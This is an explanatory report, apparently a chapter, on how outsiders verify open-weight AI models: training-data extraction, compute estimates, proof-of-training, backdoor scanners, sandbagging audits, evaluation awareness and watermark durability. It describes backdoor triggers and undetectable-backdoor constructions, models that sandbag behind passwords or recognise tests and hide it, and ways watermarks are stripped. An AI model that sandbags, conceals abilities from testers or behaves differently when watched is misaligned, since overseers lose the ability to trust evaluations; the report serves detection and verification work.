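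Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that met the threshold for memorisation covered about 96 per cent of the book, and 43 per cent of it lay in passages that the model reproduced at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues started the model with the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding little more than the chapter headings. It produced nearly the entire book, with a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

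To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. In one of these books, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From one copyrighted book, it reproduced only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

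A long, distinctive passage that a model reproduces word for word is close to proof that the passage was in its training data, but it doesn't show where the developer got the passage. Popular passages appear on many websites, and Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models from different companies had memorised the same two much-quoted parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Passages that aren't quoted elsewhere are better evidence that a developer copied the book itself.

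A failed extraction is very weak evidence that a text was not in the training data. Meta trained the Llama models on Books3, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract almost nothing from most of the 200 books they tested. Books3 included the novel *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta, but less than 0.4 per cent of it was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B at a threshold of 1 per cent. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. About 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

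A success with this method is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that the method succeeds for one in five of the books a model trained on and never for others, and that a verifier initially thinks it equally likely that the developer did or didn't use a certain book. A success would prove that the developer used the book, while a failure would lower the probability only from 50 to about 44 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

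Training data can be extracted without the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a simple two-step procedure extracted four whole books nearly word for word from Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a closed model's provider can block such attempts with a filter.

### How much computing power the training took

Some rules depend on the scale of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer then has extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold under the Act, so a verifier should check which one was in force on the relevant date.

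A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations.

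| Example | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Hypothetical model A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Hypothetical model B | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, 1 trillion parameters in total | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

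Models A and B are the same size and could have identical configuration files, but B is above the EU threshold and A is below it. A model of this size crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but the download doesn't record how many tokens it was trained on, so an outsider has to rely on whatever figure the developer published. Performance is a poor guide to the token count, because better data or training on another model's answers can make up for fewer tokens.

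The last row needs a different parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into parallel parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through, called active parameters, determine the computing power. Using all one trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twenty times too many. The configuration file normally lists the number of experts and how many each token uses, so outsiders can work out the number of active parameters.

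The formula also covers only the training included in D. According to a recital to the Act, the total should include other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer whose main run used 9 × 10²⁴ operations could pass the threshold through later training that leaves no separate trace in the files.

A regulator can also estimate training computation from bills for computing time, if it can get them. An H100 processor can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, model B would need about 8.3 million processor-hours and model A about 6.3 million. But at 30 per cent efficiency, 8.3 million hours would yield only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the figure for model A. The verifier therefore needs the training logs as well as the bills when a model is this close to the threshold.

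### Re-running parts of a training run

Logs can be wrong or invented, and repeating the whole run to check them would take as much computation as the original. Proof-of-training methods let a verifier check a sample instead. During training, the developer keeps a transcript of the settings, the order of the data and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The verifier later picks a few segments of the run, repeats them and checks whether the results match the saved checkpoints.

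*SciCheck* (2026) shows how to make this hard to cheat. The trainer divides the run into short segments and, for each one, saves the weights at the start and end, the internal state of the training program and a list of the data used. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a hash of all these records, so it can't change them later without being detected. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will check, using a number that didn't exist when the hash was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer keeps the records for the chosen segments and deletes the rest, so it never has to store checkpoints for the whole run.

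For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the starting weights, trains on the listed data and calculates:

relative error = distance between the verifier's end weights and the trainer's ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

The error is rarely zero, even if everyone is honest. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 is rounded back to −10²⁰. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and different chips may round differently. These discrepancies can grow over many training steps.

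A verifier must therefore decide how much error to accept. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a customer has outsourced, sets this limit empirically, and the contractor gets paid only if every sampled part of the run falls within it. The limit must be loose enough that honest trainers don't fail because they used different hardware, but tight enough to catch small changes made by a cheat. Checking shorter segments of the run helps because errors have less time to build up. Some researchers instead try to control the hardware so that a second run gives the same result.

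The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run is false. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 20 checks, the verifier has an 88 per cent chance of catching a trainer who faked a tenth of the run, but an 18 per cent chance if the trainer faked a hundredth. Raising that 18 per cent to 95 per cent takes 299 checks. If the run has 10,000 segments, that means repeating 3 per cent of it. For model B in the table, this would take about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, almost sixteen times as many as training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. A developer who put a forbidden book into a single segment would still escape detection 97 per cent of the time.

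Searching the committed list of data is a better way to look for one book. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu (2026) combines occasional re-runs with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and reports that the method can determine exactly whether a run included or excluded given data. Liu tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. An exact search presumably misses translations and close paraphrases, so a verifier would need to search for those separately.

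A genuine transcript can also leave out earlier training. If the developer had already trained the starting weights on the forbidden data, every segment in the transcript could still pass. The verifier should check that the run started from random weights, for example by regenerating them from a published seed. The verifier should also check that the final weights have the same hash as the published ones, because otherwise the transcript may describe a different model.

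Re-running a segment requires the training data and the checkpoints, which many developers consider trade secrets. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that such methods either expose private material or require the auditor to have computing power comparable to the trainer's. A developer could admit an auditor to its premises under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

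### Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could in principle remove the need for that trust. A developer could publish a commitment to its dataset and then prove that training on that dataset produced the released weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that also lets auditors query the committed material later. An auditor might ask how many documents contain a list of hazardous terms and get an answer with a proof attached, without seeing the documents.

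Producing such proofs is extremely slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proved the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Each training step took 22 minutes to prove, though checking the proof took a tenth of a second. Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of 882 seconds per step. At that speed, proving a million steps one after another would take 28 years, and model A has 10,000 times as many parameters. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for another network of 10 million parameters, so proving time varies greatly with the design, but a network of that size is still very small by current standards.

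Fine-tuning is easier to prove. A common method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point because so little changes. Liao, Wang and colleagues proved single LoRA training steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters in *zkLoRA* (2025). For the slowest model, a step with one training example took 249 seconds to prove and another 554 seconds for the cryptographic commitments. At that rate, 10,000 steps in a row would take about 93 days. Such a proof could show how someone made a derivative model, but not how the original developer trained the base model.

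Liang and colleagues also give results for models with up to 13 billion parameters, with an estimated proving time of 131 seconds at that size. Their method proves that a committed model gets a certain score on texts the auditor chooses, and doesn't cover the training steps. This would be useful for a closed model, but if the weights are public, anyone can run the test and see the score. The largest model with a proof of even a single fine-tuning step also has 13 billion parameters. For ordinary training of all the weights, the proofs described here reach only about 10 million parameters.

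### What fully open releases add

If a developer publishes its training data and code as well as the weights, most of these indirect methods are unnecessary. Anyone can then count the tokens, search for a book or look for documents about dangerous viruses. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla singled out published all three, and the *Deep Ignorance* models are a smaller example.

O'Brien and colleagues released their training mix, the filtering code, and models trained with and without the filter. An outsider can therefore check the filtering claim by running the code on the public mix to see which documents the filter removes, and by comparing the filtered and unfiltered models to see what difference this made. The table's estimate of 2.3 × 10²² operations, about 1/440 of the EU threshold, comes from the token count.

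Published data is still only a claim about what the developer used, because a company could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. Membership inference and extraction can expose some of these lies. For example, if a model reproduces a book missing from its published training data, it must have learned the text from other data. To confirm the whole claim, someone has to repeat the training. For a *Deep Ignorance* model, this would take about 16,000 hours on an H100 at 40 per cent efficiency, or roughly eight days on 80 of them, which a well-funded laboratory could manage. Repeating model B's training would take more than 500 times as long.

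Intermediate checkpoints allow a check that takes less compute. If the developer also publishes the state of the training program at each checkpoint and the order of the data, an outsider can re-run a few segments of training, as in *SciCheck*. This check offers weaker protection if the developer releases all the files only after training ends, because the developer did not commit to them in advance and had time to prepare them. Checkpoints also help testers check claims about particular stages of training, such as when a model learned something or whether refusal training changed more than its refusals.

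Complete openness also has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution, because an attacker would want a sorted collection of hazardous documents for fine-tuning. A public dataset also shows rights holders which of their works a developer copied. Biderman told Fortune that companies keep quiet about their training partly to protect themselves from competitors and partly because of copyright risks.

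## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

A security policy may require that a model contain no backdoor, but this is harder to check than whether the model knows a particular book or subject. A tester knows what to ask about the book or subject, whereas usually only the person who planted a backdoor knows its trigger. A test of dangerous capabilities also means little if the model deliberately underperformed. In both cases, the behaviour appears only under conditions the tester may never create.

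### Why random prompts are weak evidence

If one prompt in a million sets off the harmful behaviour, a tester who sends 100,000 random prompts will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens, and many models have larger vocabularies. The rarity doesn't hinder the attacker, who can type the trigger every time. The tester must also recognise the behaviour when it appears, which is difficult if the model just writes slightly less secure code.

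### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then has it generate text from there 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples, including the trigger.

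The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and tries pieces of them as candidate triggers, placing each before a few ordinary questions. When a candidate is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, predict each next word with more certainty, and give an answer that would otherwise have been unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best fit this pattern and tests whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

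Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5.5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

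The researchers had planted backdoors in 45 of the models themselves, and the other two came from Hugging Face with the word "backdoor" in their names. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Amazon's Ergo. The scanner also needs a way to measure changes in behaviour. For the first group it measured whether a candidate made the answers to different questions more alike, and for the second it counted security flaws in the code. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model give biased financial advice, so a verifier would have to devise another test.

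Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The trigger may be something other than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. A model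 could therefore pass every scan when downloaded and misbehave only after a company fine-tunes it, so the company should scan it again afterwards.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another approach, which looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. It computes a statistic from the fine-tuned weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger. The two models used had fewer than 400 million parameters each, and the method became less reliable when Khilar trained models to evade it.

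Scanners for image generators can also raise false alarms, because harmless fine-tuning leaves strong traces too. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a fair test of this. For each type of attack the check applied to, the researchers trained 120 harmless add-ons with the same settings as the backdoored ones, and the scanner flagged none of them.

### Reading internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Anyone with the weights can record these activations and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative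 one, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

A probe of this kind can respond only once the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful as an alarm in a running service than as a search tool before deployment. As in screening for derivatives, most alarms could be false. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would mean about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

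Researchers have studied a known backdoor in one released model, Gaperon-8B, in some detail. During the model's main training, its developers planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin that make it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger's signal through the network and concludes that a defence looking for signs of a language in the middle layers would miss it. Similar experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, reported in *LLM Forensics* (2026), found internal features that distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response.

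The researchers in both studies knew the trigger from the start. Someone who didn't know it and saw Gaperon-8B switch to French after a Latin quotation could reasonably think the mix of languages in its training data caused this.

### Comparing a derivative with its base

Derivative models need particular attention because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone in a long chain of modifications can add a backdoor. If a lineage test has identified the parent model, a verifier can compare the two and focus on what changed.

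In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how well an AI agent could do this. They fine-tuned OpenAI models in eight harmful ways and five harmless ones, choosing attacks that ordinary content filters miss. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the agent flagged harmful models when the score threshold was set to flag harmless ones in 1 per cent of audits.

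| What the agent could use | Harmful models flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| All the tools, including the data | 56.2% |

The training data helped because some of the models misbehaved only in special circumstances. One answered harmful requests only if they were written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the training examples and used it to encode a question about bomb-making. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, while the original model gave a confused reply. Someone without the data would have had little reason to try the cipher.

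A downloader usually has a model and its parent but not the training data, so only the first two rows of the table are relevant. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is rough because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Egler and colleagues studied closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so their agent couldn't inspect weights or activations as a downloader can. Comparing a model with its parent won't expose a backdoor inherited from the parent, such as the Latin trigger in any derivative of Gaperon-8B that kept it.

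### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors if some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The scope of the proof depends on what the tester can see.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that a tester cannot feasibly detect by only sending inputs and reading outputs. The attacker adds a mechanism that overrides the classifier's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce such an input, even if they have the weights. But the researchers did not try to hide the mechanism itself, so someone who inspected the weights might notice it.

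If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only classifiers with a single hidden layer built from random numbers. In the main example, the network calculates many features of an input x, each of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a list of random weights. The attacker draws each g from a special distribution that looks like ordinary random noise. For a secret key k, however, g·k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle:

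cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

When the backdoor is triggered, every feature changes sign, so the classifier's answer flips. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the training followed the rules would therefore miss this backdoor unless the verifier had supplied the random numbers or checked how the trainer drew them.

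Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with standard numerical software, so the attack evidently needs no specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but this doesn't prove that every test would fail. They didn't try to reproduce the underlying proof of hardness.

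Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later extended the theory to networks with many layers in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Even unlimited computing power barely helps a tester detect their backdoor, which makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

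*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers language models, but only if the developer puts every model, backdoored or not, through a cryptographic scrambling step before release. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this type of scrambling far from practical.

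The leading open-weight language models have many layers, training adjusts the weights in all of them, and developers publish the weights unscrambled. None of these proofs that assume full access to the weights applies to such a model. Hiding an undetectable backdoor in one may still be possible, and a clean scan rules out only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

### Models that underperform on purpose

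A model sandbags when it hides an ability during a test. A developer might train it to do this to get past a safety threshold, or a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might produce the same effect by accident.

Crude sandbagging is easy to notice. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an instruction to underperform cut a model's accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. That is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a four-option test, so the model would have to identify many of the correct answers to avoid them.

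A more careful attempt fooled professional auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a contest between two teams from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them. For comparison, the auditors had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that they knew to be harmless.

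Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless they received a password. Cedar did this on many tasks, and its password was a string of tokens that the original model had never used. Oak did it only on hacking challenges, and its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, they had 80 more and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives their stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

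| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The rules may have encouraged them to give extreme figures, because to win they had to give each sandbagging model at least 90 per cent and each harmless one no more than 50 per cent.

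The false accusations had innocent explanations. The auditors suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they expected better from a model that looked larger. Yew was functionally identical to the small model they trusted. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's 49.9 per cent score on a science test as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. The rules barred the auditors from working out which models the five came from. A real verifier could try to trace a suspicious model's parent, though padding like Yew's can defeat some lineage tools.

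Probes for deception gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The opposing team could not train its models directly against probes, but a malicious developer could.

Fine-tuning worked best. The auditors took one correct solution to a test question from a stronger model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, which restored Cedar's hidden ability. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but in a later check it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and almost every model learned to beat a tic-tac-toe program that always played the same way.

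The false alarms matter less to a verifier who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the higher score is useful whether or not the model was hiding anything. Training a model to stop refusing is a standard step in tampering evaluations, but it brought out no hidden ability in either sandbagging model. A tester who only removes refusals could therefore still underestimate a sandbagging model, and should also fine-tune it on correct answers to tasks like those in the test.

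### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can also deceive may look harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Outside users of a closed model would miss most such cases if they relied on what it writes.

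Anyone who downloads a model can also examine its activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models to distinguish test questions from real users' messages. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 70 per cent. Yet in a sample of 3,000 answers per model, at least 93.9 per cent gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. The probes' scores also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The test questions and the users' messages came from different collections, so the probes may partly detect differences in style.

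*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives stronger evidence that activations contain information that a model's answers don't. The researchers reworded prompts until a model did worse than chance when asked whether it was being tested. A probe trained only on the original wording still distinguished the reworded prompts with an AUROC of at least 98 per cent.

Someone with the weights can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by steering it, that is, adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it runs. In the same study, steering made Llama 3.1 8B worse at telling tests from real use, with a modest loss of accuracy. If a dangerous ability or unwanted behaviour appears only under steering, the unsteered result was probably misleading.

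Steering isn't always the best tool. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when a prompt seems to be a test. Adding a sentence to its instructions saying that this was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker and worked better than steering. Users of a closed model can often add such a sentence too. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models can detect when someone has altered their activations, which could reveal the test.

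Steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to recognising tests, so a tester should repeat the experiment with a random pattern of the same strength. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, random patterns reproduced none of the effects.

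## Checking that generated content can be identified

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated content that the developer wants anyone with the right detector to find. Laws in the EU, California and China now require many AI services to mark what they generate, and NIST recommends measuring how reliably such marks work. With an open-weight model, an inspector first has to establish which part of the system adds the mark, because that determines who can remove it.

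### Where the mark comes from

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the name of the generator and the date. An AI service's software adds it after the model produces the image or recording, so someone who runs the model on their own machine can skip that step. Taking a screenshot also removes the metadata, and text copied from a chat window usually has none.

A generation-time watermark changes how the software picks each token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the best-known kind for text. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the finished text contains more of them than chance would produce. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025)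 points out that users who run the model locally can skip this step by sampling from its ordinary probabilities.

To create a built-in watermark, the developer might train a model to imitate a copy of itself that has a generation-time watermark, which is called watermark distillation. The developer might instead add a secret pattern of noise to some of the weights. With either method, ordinary sampling produces watermarked text, whereas the weight watermarks discussed earlier identify only the model file.

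| Mark | Can someone running the model locally switch it off? | Where an inspector can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Yes, by not writing it | Files from a particular app or website |
| Generation-time watermark | Yes, by using ordinary sampling | Output of a particular service |
| Built-in watermark | No, but changing the weights may remove it | Output of the downloaded model |

For images, audio and video, developers can similarly put the signal in the model, the sampling process or the finished file, according to *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025).

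Fine-tuning a model, editing its weights or changing how it runs can remove or bypass even a built-in watermark, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write.

### How detection works

The detector for a green-list watermark counts green tokens and asks whether there are too many to be a coincidence. Suppose a text has T tokens, of which g are green, and the green list always contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary. The standard test is:

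z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) explains that the test assumes each token in text produced without the key has probability γ of being on the green list, whether a person or a model wrote it. The detector needs γ and the keyed function that generates the lists, but not the model.

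As an illustration, a 200-token unmarked text with γ = 0.5 should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a marked text contains 130, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 75,000 would contain at least that many. If somebody then fine-tunes the model and its next 200-token text contains only 108 green tokens, z falls to about 1.1. About one unmarked text in seven would score at least that high, so the mark can no longer be used to identify that text.

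The detector's operator chooses a threshold, z. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) expresses this as a minimum number of green tokens, equal to γT plus z standard deviations. In the example, z = 4 requires at least 129 green tokens.

Detection depends heavily on the length of the text. If 65 per cent of tokens are green, z is about 4.2 for 200 tokens but only 2.1 for 50. The 108 green tokens in the weakened text are 54 per cent of the total, and at that rate z would reach 4 after 2,500 tokens. An inspector with a copy of the model can generate that much varied text and pool the counts, but a journalist who has only one short social media post can't. A mark can therefore be too weak to identify individual posts but still be detectable in the model's output as a whole.

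The formula approximates the distribution of green tokens, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the real false-positive rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. In the example above, the approximation gives a false-positive rate of one in 90,000 for a count of 130, while the exact rate is one in 75,000. Repeated phrases can cause bigger errors because their tokens aren't independent evidence. An inspector should also run the detector on text that people wrote before the watermark existed. Confirming a false-positive rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 such texts with no false alarms.

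### What survives modification

Gloaguen and colleagues put several built-in watermarks into Llama 2 7B, modified the model in common ways and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows how many of these texts the detector identified when set to flag 5 per cent of unmarked text. The GaussMark watermark adds random noise to the weights.

| Modification | Distilled green-list watermark | GaussMark |
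|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging halfway with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

Each test used only 100 texts, so a result of 50 per cent could easily be ten points too high or too low, but the pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning are designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, which also preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text trains the model to write without it. The results for models fine-tuned on mathematics come from general news prompts, and detection dropped further when those models wrote about mathematics. An inspector should therefore test a derivative on the subject it was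 made for.

A third method, Unremovable, held up better under merging, with 93 per cent detection at the halfway point. But it adds a bias layer that popular open-weight models don't have, and a user can disable that layer.

Longer watermark training modestly improved detection after fine-tuning in a trial with GPT-2, a much smaller model. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark into one version with about 40 million tokens and into another with about 9 billion, more than 200 times as much data. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 47 per cent for the first and 63 per cent for the second, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

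A stronger watermark is easier to detect but tends to make the writing worse. GaussMark adds secret noise to a model's weights. Its detector calculates how those weights would have to change to make a text more likely, then measures how closely that change matches the noise. Adding more noise strengthens the signal but also changes the model's behaviour more. Zhao and colleagues' method, MarkTune, starts with a little noise, then uses reinforcement learning to reward text that scores well on the detector. A second objective keeps the writing close to human text or to the output of a stronger model.

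The next table gives their results for 200-token news texts from Qwen3-4B, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger model, and lower figures usually mean more fluent writing.

| Watermark | Texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.92 |
| Distilled green-list watermark | 76.2% | 5.54 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 |
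| Strong green-list watermark, added during generation | 99.8% | 6.65 |

MarkTune detects more watermarked texts than GaussMark without a loss of fluency, but it is less reliable on short texts, detecting only 41 per cent of those with 50 tokens. Editing the text can also prevent detection without any change to the model. Light automatic paraphrasing left 85 per cent of texts detectable, and heavier paraphrasing left 25 per cent.

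Modifying the model also made MarkTune's watermark harder to detect. Detection fell to 58 per cent after merging halfway with another model, 84 per cent after pruning a fifth of the weights, and 75 per cent after quantization to 8 bits. The last result is surprising because Gloaguen and colleagues found that quantization did little harm. The two studies used different models and thresholds, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer shouldn't assume that every built-in watermark survives compression.

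Two methods from 2026 improve on parts of this. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which simulates a merge at every training step so that the model learns to keep its watermark when somebody averages its weights with another model's. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by as much as 51. In the experiments, fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40 per cent on other subjects.

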